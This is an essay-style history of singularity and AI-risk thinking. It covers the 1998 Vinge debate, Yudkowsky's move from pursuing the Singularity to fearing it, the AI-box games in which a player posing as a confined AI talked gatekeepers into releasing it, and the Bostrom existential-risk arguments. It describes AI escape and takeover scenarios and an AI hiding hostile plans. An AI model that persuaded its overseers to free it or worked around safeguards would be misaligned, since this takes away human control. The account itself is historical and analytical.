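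Bostrom began by separating three things that people called the singularity: verticality, a point at which technology develops extremely fast; superintelligence, the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence; and unpredictability, a point beyond which nobody can predict anything, except perhaps what follows directly from physics. Vinge appeared to believe in all three, but Bostrom could not tell which of them belonged to the definition. If the first two came true and the third did not, it was unclear whether a singularity would have occurred and Vinge would have been partly mistaken about it, or whether there would have been no singularity at all.

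Bostrom's claims do not quite match the three that Yudkowsky distinguished nine years later. Unpredictability is the strong form of Yudkowsky's prediction limit. Verticality is a result, and the intelligence explosion is one mechanism that could produce it. Bostrom does not include a regular curve of accelerating change, and he lists the arrival of superintelligence as a separate claim, which can be true even if nothing else speeds up.

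He wrote mostly about unpredictability, an idea he thought had become a mental block. If the Singularity were unpredictable, nobody would have any reason to steer it, since no action taken now would have foreseeable results afterwards. But some things looked predictable to him. A superintelligence would probably spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several competed, economics would explain part of their behaviour. Most importantly, people would build the first superintelligence, or become it, and so could influence its values. It could then use its advanced technology to make the world conform to those values. Predicting the long-run future would therefore mean asking which values influential people were likely to hold when the time came, and what arrangement of matter would best satisfy each.

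Bostrom added that great intelligence would not lead a machine to rebel in favour of some worthier goal. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible, though he could not think why anyone would build one. He thought a machine might also end up with unintended values, but only through a serious mistake. Bostrom had therefore already stated the two premises that matter most for the later argument about danger, that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal and that it would be able to impose it. But in 1998 he considered such a mistake unlikely, so anyone arguing for alarm still had to show that it was easy to make.

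Yudkowsky, by contrast, argued that if moral questions have true answers, superintelligent beings would be better than humans at finding them and more likely to act on them. He warned against giving an AI any fixed goals and declared that his allegiance was to the Singularity first and humanity second, a position he gave up within a few years. His argument assumes that being very intelligent leads to caring about what is good, which Bostrom denied. Vinge replied that he felt a strong emotional pull towards Yudkowsky's view and that this ought to make him careful. He noted that many ideologies have succeeded by calling an event both good and inevitable, whether or not the claims were true.

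Hanson criticized the idea of runaway self-improvement itself. To him, people seemed to picture an engineer that repeatedly makes itself 1% smarter, a little faster each time. This leads to infinite intelligence in a finite time only if the task stays equally hard. Suppose the first improvement takes a month. If the difficulty never changes, the engineer completes infinitely many improvements in 101 months. If each improvement is 1% harder than the last, the extra skill only offsets the extra difficulty, so every improvement takes a month and intelligence grows by about 13% a year. If each is 2% harder, progress slows down.

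Hanson thought that improvements usually do get harder, because people make the easiest ones first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and the benefit of further study eventually declines. Average scores on intelligence tests had risen for most of a century without accelerating. Engineers had far better computers than their predecessors, but chips did not improve any faster, since the design work had also become harder. These cases show that a feedback loop need not explode, but they don't rule out an explosion inside a machine, because none of them involves a mind that can inspect and rewrite itself.

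More, the founder of the movement, was nearly as sceptical, and expected a "Surge, not a Singularity". He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, and their scientists have not yet made anything smarter. A fast thinker would still have to wait for experimental results. To change the world, it would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, most of which would work at their own pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly rose.

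Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, dismissed the idea, arguing that a simple resistive term removes any singularity and that in practice there is always some resistance. In the hyperbolic equation dx/dt = kx², with k at 0.02, a resistance of 0.0002x³ does stop growth at x = 100. But a resistance proportional to x cannot stop growth once x has passed a certain size. A critic therefore has to show that resistance increases faster than whatever drives the growth, not just that it exists.

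Chislenko had a different complaint about trends. He said that forecasters had first followed population and then energy use, and that growth in both had slowed. They then turned to expansion into space, but switched to computer memory and speed before that expansion had time to slow. He expected them to lose interest in computing too, and recalled working out with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. He added that a million times more computing power might yield only a lot of very fast insects. Vinge answered that computing is a special case because it has a plausible link to superhuman minds that the earlier trends lacked.

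Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, doubted that superintelligent machines would want to dominate people, since they might occupy a niche in which humans have no interest, as bacteria do. Sandberg considered whether one group could use such a machine to gain power over everybody else, and thought it unlikely because there would be competitors and early prototypes. The technology would have to be practically unstoppable, and its owner would have to be far ahead, able to detect every rival project and willing to risk desperate counter-attacks. The United States built nuclear weapons first but could not stop others from developing them. Vinge agreed in part, but wrote that there might be a real extinction event if two countries raced to build the first superhuman intellect, each spying on the other and taking bigger risks as the race neared its end.

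### The argument about speed

Several commentators disliked the word "singularity" because it suggests that something becomes infinite, and Vinge agreed that he had never meant that. He repeated the point in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, which describes a singularity as a place where some regularity is lost. He also conceded that his mild claim, that a superhuman world would be harder to understand than earlier change, was more credible than his strong one, although he still intuitively favoured the strong version.

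This satisfied Hanson, who turned to timing. In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, he wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that descendants with a billion years to improve their technology might become superhuman and very hard to imagine. Vinge expected the first superhuman machine within decades, and the same change within a few years after that. His argument for such speed was still the analogy with evolution. Hanson read it as a claim that progress depends on the speed of the processors involved, and he raised two objections. Progress had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while the human brain ran at the same speed. Computers had also become vastly faster over the twentieth century, with little effect on the rate of progress.

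Finney answered that computers might have little effect on progress until they made up a large share of the world's total thinking power. If the trend continued, he said, they would dominate that total within a few decades. Hanson granted that this was a plausible way to think about growth, but it implied that output would double about every two years. That would be extraordinarily fast for an economy but still much slower than the runaway growth Vinge had described.

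The closest thing to a coherent argument for explosive growth that Hanson could find was in an essay by Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky supposed that computer speeds double every two years while humans do the research, and that computers as capable as those researchers then take over. The computers would need two years for the next doubling, one year for the doubling after that because they would be thinking twice as fast, then six months, and so on. Speed would grow hyperbolically and become infinite after four years.

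Hanson objected that the model did not fit past data. If the rate depends on the number of minds in the world, it should have risen as the world's population tripled after 1930, but it had not. If it depends on the number of researchers in the computer industry, then doubling their number the following year should halve the doubling time, which nobody expected. Sullivan added that the feedback loop already existed, since engineers use each generation of chips to design the next, and that it had so far produced exponential growth but no explosion.

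Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the calculation to illustrate positive feedback, and that it was pessimistic because it left out nanotechnology and improvements in the quality of thought. He then said his real reason for expecting the Singularity was that he thought he could bring it about himself. With hardware equal to a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he expected to create a machine with superhuman scientific ability in five years, and the Singularity to follow between one hour and one year later. No one else could check this forecast, because it rested on his confidence in a design he had not built.

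### Vinge's concept or a real event

By 11 September Hanson was frustrated that subscribers kept defending their own versions of the singularity, so no single version was discussed long enough to be criticised. He decided to stop answering Yudkowsky, whose theory of self-improving AI differed from Vinge's.

In the thread *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) thought Vinge's idea was correct but too abstract to test. He argued that a debate needed a specific model with assumptions that people could challenge, such as a particular AI design, and that without one the two sides could only trade analogies. He listed what he considered the questions of fact, including how long computing would keep improving, how an AI that rewrites itself would develop, and how society would react.

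Hanson (1998) answered that he had wanted Vinge to flesh out and defend his own claims. If Vinge could not or would not, Hanson would settle for people agreeing that Vinge had not supported his vision with a coherent analysis. He had chosen one man's concept to avoid an "elephant that becomes all things to all people". An hour later Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that Hanson was treating the Singularity as a concept in Vinge's mind, while he himself was asking about "*Earth's* Singularity", a real event that happens to a civilisation and that Vinge had noticed, not invented.

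Yudkowsky was right that the future does not depend on what Vinge had in mind, and that a detailed mechanism gives critics more to examine than a metaphor. But calling the Singularity a real event assumes an answer to the question Hanson was asking. People can study an eclipse without agreeing on a definition because they can point to one, but with the Singularity they had only descriptions to show that they meant the same thing. Yudkowsky's own position was also unstable, since he expected most serious flaws in his version to appear in Vinge's too, yet admitted that his whole analysis would be irrelevant if superhuman intelligence came from improving human brains.

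Vinge's message arrived on 16 September, and Hanson forwarded it to the list. In *Singularity: Vinge responds*, Vinge (1998) reduced his position to two points. The first was that if technical progress continues for some more years, it is plausible that someone will create superhuman intelligence. The second was that once it exists, progress will take forms "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He treated the rest as speculation, which he enjoyed but did not claim to have proved.

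He sorted the possibilities into a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff and no recognisable singularity. His notes of 2003 define a hard takeoff as a transition to superhuman control within a few hundred hours, and a soft one as a transition that takes decades or more than a century. If he had been asked to bet in 1998, he would have ranked a very hard takeoff first, beginning in a network of many small devices. He ranked no singularity second, on the grounds that people might never learn to manage complex software. Intelligence amplification tied for third with a gentle merging of humanity and its machines into one global organism. He was very unsure, since he ranked a change that takes weeks just ahead of no change at all, and his two points reflect this by leaving out speed.

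Hanson gave up, concluding that, as far as he could see, Vinge now meant only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". In Hanson's view, Vinge also had dramatic opinions about when this would happen and how fast, but did not treat them as part of the concept and was not willing to defend them. The complaint was largely fair. Vinge's restatement keeps only one of the three Singularity claims, the prediction limit, in its modest form. It treats the intelligence explosion, which had given the 1993 essay its urgency, as one scenario among several.

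One subscriber, Michael Lorrey, wanted to weaken the prediction limit further. He saw the singularity as a horizon that recedes as people approach it, because they grow more intelligent on the way. Vinge agreed that a person who became superhuman would see it that way, but he doubted that they would still be the same person in any useful sense. He compared the change to a four-cell embryo developing into a child. On this view, the limit applies only to people who are left behind or never get the chance to change, and they are the ones who face the danger of extinction.

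### What the group could not test

By the end of the debate, nobody defended literal infinity, and Vinge had given up "unknowable" as a considered claim, even if he still liked the word. This allowed arguments about danger, which the strong limit on prediction had ruled out. The two sides did not settle how fast machines would improve, because they had no agreed measure of progress and no machine to observe. Yudkowsky parodied the debate in the language of the King James Bible. In his parody, each participant sees the Singularity through his own profession, the economist as one more revolution at a knowable pace and the programmer as a triumph of intelligence, and at the end "they are still debating".

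A remark by Vinge is the most useful evidence of what the group took for granted. He wrote that people elsewhere mostly objected that nobody could build a machine as intelligent as a human, while people on the list mostly objected to his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. Max More had noticed the same thing, and had no doubt himself that human-level AI would come. Since this was not in dispute, Vinge ended up making the opposing case himself, with his law about software. A group of AI researchers in 1998 would have spent much of its time debating whether human-level AI was possible.

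Hanson had tried to bring in such people. He invited 34 people, including the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec, the economists Hal Varian and Brad De Long, I. J. Good, and Gunther Stent, the biologist whose prediction of an end to progress Vinge had used as the alternative to a Singularity. None of these six was among the thirteen who sent comments. The commenters were mostly list regulars, futurists and science-fiction writers. They disagreed sharply, and some of the best objections came from the movement's own leaders, but they all already thought the subject deserved two weeks of their time.

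Participants in the 1998 debate said little about extinction. None of the fifteen posts in the selection by Finney and colleagues argues at length about whether superhuman machines would kill people. The nearest is a joke by Mitchell Porter, who announced that he had settled the open questions by flipping a coin. He reported that a superintelligence would be incomprehensible and would not raise humans to its own level, but that it was still uncertain whether it would leave them alone. Although Vinge had named the danger five years earlier and Bostrom had described a machine with a worthless goal, they argued mainly about how fast the change would come and whether anyone could understand it.

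The debate later reached a wider public through the movement's own channels. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprinted the comments of eight participants in an anthology from the academic publisher Wiley. One of the eight, More, was also one of the book's two editors, so publication by Wiley made the old arguments look more respectable but did not show that anyone outside the movement had tested them.

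## How Yudkowsky came to see the Singularity as a danger

In the 1998 debate Eliezer Yudkowsky put the Singularity ahead of humanity and wanted it soon. By the end of 2002 he thought his early plans for AI would have been disastrous if anyone had carried them out. Documents from the time show part of this change, and Yudkowsky described the rest in a series of 2008 blog posts, reprinted on the website Read the Sequences. He wrote the posts from memory and found his old work too painful to reread, so the documents are better evidence where the two overlap.

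### The case for haste

Yudkowsky was at first an enthusiast for technology in general. In *Raised in Technophilia*, on Read the Sequences, he named as a major influence a Jerry Pournelle book he read at age nine, which responded to forecasts of famine and exhausted resources. He later borrowed Vernor Vinge's *True Names* from a library and found a sentence about a point where human history passes beyond human understanding. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), he told the Extropian mailing list that when he read it, he knew at once how he would spend the rest of his life.

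Yudkowsky wrote "Staring into the Singularity" at seventeen, a few months after reading Vinge. In *Sites*, a message to the same list, Yudkowsky (1996) described the essay as an attempt to drive home how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be. The essay also offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" These ideas conflict, since nobody can tell whether an incomprehensible future is worth hurrying towards.

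Yudkowsky had used his intelligence to work out his own ethics, so he assumed that a far greater intelligence would have far better ethics. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* he wrote that he had believed superintelligence would "necessarily imply supermorality". People objected at the time that intelligence has nothing to do with being good, but he dismissed them because he had heard adults play down intelligence all his life.

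In 1997 Yudkowsky tried to prove the belief, using an argument he later reconstructed in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. He reasoned that life either has a meaning or has none. If it has none, every choice is worth the same. If it has one, philosophers have failed to find it in 2,500 years, but a superintelligence could find it and act on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two possibilities are equally likely, and that building the machine is worth +100 if life has meaning and zero if it has none. The expected value of building it is then +50, and it stays positive as long as there is some chance that life has meaning. He thought that if the machine wiped out humanity, either this would be right or nothing would be right, and that neither was a reason not to build it.

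The calculation leaves out the case in which things matter a great deal and the machine does not care about them. If that case has a probability of 10% and a value of −1,000, and the other two cases have a probability of 45% each, the expected value falls to −55. Yudkowsky later traced the omission to having pictured "right" as something that compels any mind that understands it, without ever asking whether such a thing exists.

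He also had a practical reason to hurry, since he feared that nanotechnology weapons would arrive before superintelligence and end intelligent life on Earth. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) listed the technologies and resources needed to bring about the Singularity and proposed an institution to do the work. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000, with start-up money from a supporter, Brian Atkins. According to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he aimed in those years to get any superintelligence at all, by any method that looked promising. He would have liked an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to try every method at once.

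### Friendly AI as a backup plan

In 2000 Yudkowsky noticed what seemed a small flaw. Some people might not want an AI to kill them even if life had no meaning, which would give them a reason to oppose his project and support one that respected this wish. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he recalled thinking of Atkins, who was paying for the institute and would presumably rather not die. Yudkowsky therefore began to work out how programmers could give an AI a morality, as a fallback in case superintelligences did not find one for themselves. He says that working out the details changed his mind, because he could no longer leave "rightness" as a mystery for the machine to solve.

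In April, Yudkowsky (2001) told the Extropian list in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* that what began as a small subpaper on the fallback had reached 740 kilobytes, twice the length of the paper on building the AI. A shorter introduction, KurzweilAI's *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), contrasted a Friendly AI with the hostile machines of *The Matrix* and *Terminator*.

The finished text, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), came out in June. In it, Yudkowsky defined Friendly AI as producing actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in systems advanced enough to make real plans. The definition covers systems far beyond human level, so it rules out any method that relies on the AI being limited or misinformed. He took his standard of caution from bridge-building, where the engineer should assume ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks, while someone forecasting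 the toll income should assume little traffic.

| Question | Cautious forecast | Cautious design |
|---|---|---|
| How fast does the AI pass human level? | Months or years | Hours or weeks |
| How powerful is it? | It needs human cooperation | It has its own nanotechnology |
| Can people see what it is thinking? | Yes | No, and it could hide hostile plans |
| Can people fix mistakes? | Someone can pull the plug | They must "get it right the first time" |

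Yudkowsky also thought very rapid improvement was the most likely outcome, but his case for preparing did not depend on that. An AI that ran a city's traffic could kill a few million people, while one with advanced nanotechnology could kill billions. A 0.1% chance of killing six billion people amounts to six million expected deaths, about as bad as a traffic disaster that was certain to happen.

Yudkowsky thought that choosing which rules to give a machine, the subject of most arguments about machine ethics, was the easier part of the problem. He was certain that programmers would make mistakes about right and wrong, so the AI had to be able to learn better values and, above all, to want to learn them. An AI without that desire might understand human values perfectly without adopting them. He still wanted a machine that would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about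 what that was, but he now expected this only from a machine designed to seek what was right.

His plans changed more slowly than his theory. By his own account, he was still treating Friendly AI as a contingency plan in 2001, putting the chance that he had been wrong first at 10% and then at 20%. He gave up the idea of an open-source project but still wanted to start programming as soon as the institute had the money. The book's table of contents puts a minus sign beside both regulation and relinquishment (a decision not to develop the technology).

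This retreat ended in late 2002, when he worked out what his 1997 proposals would have done. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he added that it would have been too proud to say he had almost destroyed the world, because the plans were barely coherent. The institute had originally set out to cause an intelligence explosion, but *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, later described its aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from one.

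### The argument that replaced it

What finally changed his mind, according to a reader's summary in *[SEQ RERUN] My Naturalistic Awakening*, was the idea of an optimization process. This is anything that steers the world towards some outcomes and away from others. Natural selection is one, and it has produced eyes, wings and parasites without any interest in what is right. Once Yudkowsky saw intelligence in this way, he could ask how well a machine steers and where it is steering as separate questions. He developed the resulting argument in 2004 and in a 2008 chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", which appeared in an Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophes. It makes three claims:

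1. Greater intelligence makes a system better at achieving whatever goals it has, and does not by itself give it good ones.
2. Only a small part of all possible goals would leave people with a future they want.
3. A system that improves itself may quickly become too powerful to correct, so its makers may have no second attempt.

A simple argument supports the claim that intelligence can serve any goal, which Bostrom later named the orthogonality thesis. Suppose a machine ranks its options by how much good they do and picks the best. Reversing the ranking would make it pick the worst, but it would be just as good at predicting and planning. In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky also used the claim to criticize optimists and pessimists who predict what a superintelligence will do from its power alone. A superintelligence could build cheesecakes the size of cities, but that doesn't mean the future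 will be full of giant cheesecakes, because the machine would also need a goal that led it to build them.

Some philosophers still defend the assumption he gave up. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* argues that a machine with general intelligence would come to realise that pleasure is worth pursuing and suffering is bad. This might be true of some machines, but it would remove the worry only if it were true of every machine that anyone is likely to build, and if those machines also acted on what they realised.

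The claim that good goals are rare rests on examples of goals that sound harmless. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagined an AI trained to make humans smile. It might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces, which would satisfy the goal better than people do. An AI whose users pressed a reward button whenever it pleased them might instead fill the solar system with ever larger records of its own reward.

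Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin who had proposed training machines on human expressions of happiness, thought the example was unfair. He argued that a system clever enough to rebuild the galaxy could surely tell a smiley face from a happy person. Yudkowsky agreed, but he doubted that this ability would change the system's goal, since training would have fixed the goal before the system became clever. Hibbard does have a point about the word "rare", though. Engineers do not choose goals at random, so the probability of disaster depends on how accurately they can give a system the goal they intend, not on the proportion of good goals among all possible ones. In 2004 nobody had a system capable enough to test that accuracy.

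The claim that people get only one attempt depends most on how fast machines improve. If an AI takes decades to overtake people, they can watch weaker versions go wrong and correct the method, but if it takes a few days, they can't recover from the first serious mistake. Robin Hanson disputed the fast scenario in a long exchange with Yudkowsky in 2008, which the institute published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

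Yudkowsky also changed his mind about accelerating progress in computing, which he had once welcomed because it brought the Singularity closer. In 2004 he wrote that Moore's law steadily lowered the skill needed to wipe out humanity. With enough computing power, he argued, people could stumble on a self-improving program by trial and error, but the extra power would not help them give the program good goals.

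The 2004 paper also proposed a goal for a Friendly AI. In its example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and hands over box A does what Fred asked but doesn't give him what he wants. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to apply this distinction to all of humanity. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and act where those wishes agreed. It should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. If the wishes were too confused to predict, it should shut down or call a programmer rather than guess.

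Yudkowsky gave no method for calculating any of this, and nobody has since found out whether people's wishes would agree even under ideal conditions. He warned readers that this was the part most fun to argue about. He worried more that, without a way to give a machine any precise and lasting goal, its designers' intentions would make no difference.

### SL4, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

Yudkowsky found readers for these ideas in three places. One was a mailing list called SL4, short for "shock level four", which he started around the time of the institute's founding. The name came from a scale he had devised to rank people by how radical a future they could contemplate without alarm. Someone at level zero is comfortable with the technology of the day. Level one includes virtual reality, level two very long lives and genetic engineering, level three nanotechnology and uploading, and level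 four the Singularity. He advised against introducing people to ideas more than one level above their own.

The SL4 mailing list admitted only people at ease with the Singularity, so members could discuss the design of a superintelligence without first defending the idea that one was possible, but they were also unlikely to question the list's premises. They did test one part of the argument. Several people thought that programmers could keep a dangerous AI safely confined, as Eric Drexler had proposed and Vinge had denied. In 2002 Yudkowsky played the confined AI in two text conversations of at least two hours each. Both opponents had been sure that they would refuse to let him out, but both agreed to do so. He later won one of three further games played for money. The games showed that even a human could persuade some confident people to release the AI, but he kept the transcripts secret,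 so nobody else could examine how.

In late 2006, Hanson and Yudkowsky began Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human reasoning, with the support of Bostrom's institute at Oxford. The blog reached people who had no interest in transhumanism, and readers who came for the psychology went on to read about AI. Yudkowsky wrote on it almost every day for more than two years, and he used his own history as a case study in how a clever person can defend a bad idea.

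They did not all agree with him. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had been reading the blog for two years when he explained in *The Singularity Is Far* why he did not spend his life worrying about the Singularity. He said that people could not yet answer much easier questions that had to come first, and he gave the same reason for not working on the most famous open problem in his field.

Another reader, Shane Legg, objected in the comments on Yudkowsky's (2008) *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on doing it first would lose the race and have no influence on the outcome. He also doubted that anyone could solve it without a concrete AI design to work on. Yudkowsky answered that Friendliness could not be added later, because the whole machine was meant to do the right thing. Another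 commenter, Vladimir Nesov, added that there was no point in being first to build a machine that would kill everyone. Legg replied that Yudkowsky's group was one small group among many, working on a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. Legg seems to have been right about the race. He co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, while Yudkowsky's institute never built a powerful AI. But his objection does not address whether the winner's machine will be safe.

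In early 2009 Yudkowsky moved his posts to a new site, LessWrong, where anyone could publish and readers voted on posts. For the first two months the site asked members not to discuss AI or the Singularity, so that it would attract people interested in reasoning generally. Its main contribution was to bring more people into the discussion. Objections that a dozen people had once raised on a mailing list now came from thousands, including programmers and students who later worked on AI safety. But most of them had learned the subject from Yudkowsky's essays, so their agreement with him was not independent evidence that he was right.

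### Transhumanists who did not follow

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, did not object to machines replacing people. In *Mind Children* (1988) he described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, who would one day outgrow their parents and leave them to fade away. In a 1995 interview he compared the people left behind to a spent rocket stage. He thought their disappearance mattered little, because species have always died out and what counts is what comes after them.

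In 1998 Yudkowsky held a view close to Moravec's, but he later argued against Moravec's assumption that the machines would inherit what is worth having in human culture, as children do. A machine that fills space with smiley faces would have inherited none of this, and people could not console themselves that it was carrying on their work. Someone can therefore share Moravec's values and still fear a successor like this one.

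Max More disagrees about how much people lose through caution. Since 2004 he has argued for a "proactionary principle", under which anyone who wants to restrict a technology must also count what people would lose without it. The online magazine Mindplex reported his current view in *An extropian festival* (2026). He argues that going without advanced AI is dangerous too, because ageing is on course to kill everyone now alive and advanced AI might prevent this.

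Yudkowsky shares the premise, and in 2008 he still named death and old age as the worst things that happen to people. His disagreement with More is partly a matter of arithmetic. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.7% of the eight billion alive. Suppose, as the assumption most favourable to More, that a safe superintelligence would end all death on the day it arrived. Counting only people now living, a year's delay would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. More's argument therefore holds only if the danger is small or delay does little to reduce it. Cryonics, if it works, weakens his argument further, because fewer of the people who died during the delay would be lost for good. More himself ran the cryonics organisation Alcor for most of the 2010s.

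### The book of 2025 and the debate of 2026

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of his institute (by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book kept the three claims but gave a new reason for thinking that engineers will miss their target. In 2001 Yudkowsky had expected programmers to design an AI's goals deliberately. Companies now train large networks on vast amounts of data and cannot read the inner workings of the resulting systems, which the book describes as grown rather than crafted. Opaque AI, which Yudkowsky had once listed as a cautious assumption, had become normal. He and Soares concluded that any superintelligence built by such methods would kill everyone, and they called for an international ban.

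In January 2026 Yudkowsky debated this online with More, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, an artist, designer and longtime leading figure in the movement. Mindplex's reporter belongs to what he calls the hardline pro-AI camp, and he does not always record who said what. By his account, Yudkowsky now regards Friendly AI as a failed project. Yudkowsky proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that broke it, and he would count the result as a success if humanity survived, even if it led to a conventional war. In 2001, by contrast, he had put a minus sign beside regulation.

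The others thought today's opaque systems might only be tools for building something more transparent. They also wanted to rely on many imperfect safeguards, layered like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes do not line up. If three safeguards each stop 90% of failures independently, only one failure in a thousand gets past all of them. This approach is sound for accidents and ordinary misuse. It is much weaker against a superintelligence trying to escape, which would search for a way through all three at once, so the safeguards would no longer fail independently. Vita-More pointed out that the four of them were good people who had known each other for decades and were "not aligned" either. But Yudkowsky's argument is about a machine that could overpower the others, which none of the four could do.

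## Bostrom's moral case for reducing existential risk

Yudkowsky argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone unless its makers solved a hard problem first. How much people should give up to prevent this depends on how bad extinction would be, compared with other disasters and with the deaths that delaying the technology would allow. Nick Bostrom addressed this question in papers from 2002 onwards. He treated the future that transhumanists hoped for, with long lives, copied minds and settled galaxies, as something of great value that humanity could lose.

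### Four ways to lose the future

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and an existential risk is global and terminal. An existential disaster would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He divided such disasters into four classes.

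| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life dies out suddenly | Someone releases self-copying nanorobots that consume the biosphere |
| Crunch | People survive but never become posthuman | A world government stops technological progress for good |
| Shriek | A posthuman world arises but achieves very little of what is desirable | One uploaded person improves himself, takes over and stops others from uploading |
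| Whimper | A posthuman world gradually loses what people value | Competition eliminates every mind that spends time on anything unproductive |

Bostrom listed badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the bangs, after nanotechnology weapons, nuclear war and the possibility that humanity lives in a computer simulation that someone switches off. He imagined a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculator, an example similar to his later one about paperclips. He also included superintelligence among the shrieks, where it takes over and pursues faulty goals, and among the remedies. He argued that people would have to face its dangers sooner or later, and that an early superintelligence could help with the other risks, for example by quickly designing defences against nanorobots.

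Bostrom's definition of existential risk relies on transhumanist values, most clearly in the class he called "crunches", in which humanity survives but never becomes posthuman. He would count this as an existential disaster even if people lived in peace and comfort for another billion years. He wrote that nobody should blame technology for creating existential risk, because without technology such a disaster would be certain. This argument works only for someone who already thinks a posthuman future would be far better than a good human one. Anyone who disagrees can leave out crunches and keep the other classes of risk. Most of Bostrom's practical advice would still apply, since he thought crunches much less likely than "bangs", or sudden extinction.

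Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25%. He based this personal judgement on a survey of scenarios and some indirect arguments, such as the absence of any sign of alien civilisations. He added that the subject would deserve serious attention even if the probability were 1%. He also proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster.

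*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that this definition is needlessly strict and relegates planetary-scale violence to a lesser category. The objection is stronger against maxipok than against the definition. Bostrom had written that a risk humanity could recover from might still be horrible, and gave a decade of Nazi-style rule as an example. But maxipok gives preventing such horrors a lower priority than preventing extinction, and he contrasted work on existential risk with "feel-good projects".

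The paper came out of transhumanist circles. Bostrom described it in the Foresight Institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios* as an expanded version of a talk at a gathering of the institute, which Eric Drexler had co-founded to promote nanotechnology. Bostrom was at Yale when the paper passed peer review at the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, formerly the *Journal of Transhumanism*.

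### Ten million years for one percentage point

A year later, the philosophy journal *Utilitas* published his estimate of how much was at stake. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) started from the starlight that shines unused on empty space. He estimated how many people could live on this energy in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, first as minds running on computers and then as biological humans.

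| | Minds on computers | Biological humans |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| Capacity of each star | 10⁴² operations per second | 10¹⁰ people |
| Needed for one mind | 10¹⁷ operations per second | – |
| Lives lost per century of delay | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Lives lost per second of delay | about 10²⁹ | over 10¹³ |

The last row is the row above divided by about three billion, the number of seconds in a century. In the first column this gives 3 × 10²⁸, which Bostrom rounded up. Stars burn at the same rate whether or not anyone has settled near them, so each second of delay removes a second from the fully settled future.

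The larger figure depends on several transhumanist assumptions. Its estimate of a star's computing capacity comes from an unpublished manuscript by the futurist Robert Bradbury, who imagined planet-sized computers built with Drexler's nanotechnology. It also assumes that a simulated brain would have experiences, and that these would be worth having. The smaller figure avoids assumptions about computers and consciousness, but it still assumes that ten billion people would live around an average star.

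Bostrom argued that utilitarians, who want as much total well-being as possible, should put reducing existential risk ahead of settling space sooner, even though settling the supercluster one second earlier would add more lives than any charity could save. If the settled future lasted a billion equally good years, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point would be worth 1% of that, or ten million years, while a delay would only remove years from the beginning. Galaxies last for several billion years, so Bostrom wrote that reducing the risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of over ten million years.

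The number of lives per second cancels out because it multiplies both the gain from safety and the loss from delay, so someone who thinks that copied minds are impossible gets the same figure of ten million years. The result depends on the future being very long, its value being spread fairly evenly over time, and humanity being reasonably secure once it has got through the danger. On the same assumptions, a ten-year delay would be justified if it lowered the risk by one in a hundred million, provided that other dangers did not increase in the meantime.

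Bostrom made a separate argument for people who think that morality concerns only those who exist now or will exist regardless of what we do. On this person-affecting view, nobody is harmed by never being born. Extinction would still cut short about six billion lives by an average of 40 years each, which he considered comparable in scale to world poverty and disease. Preventing it would therefore be very important, but would not automatically outrank everything else.

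Bostrom then returned to the hope that some people now alive might live to enjoy the future after humanity has settled space. Citing Vinge's essay on the Singularity and research on medical nanotechnology, he said it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below 1%. A 1% chance of living a billion years is worth ten million expected years, if later years are as valuable as earlier ones. This gives the person-affecting utilitarian a strong reason to avoid extinction and an equally strong reason to hurry, because people who die of old age before then would miss it. Only the total utilitarian, who also counts people not yet born, should always choose safety over speed.

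### Technological maturity and longtermism

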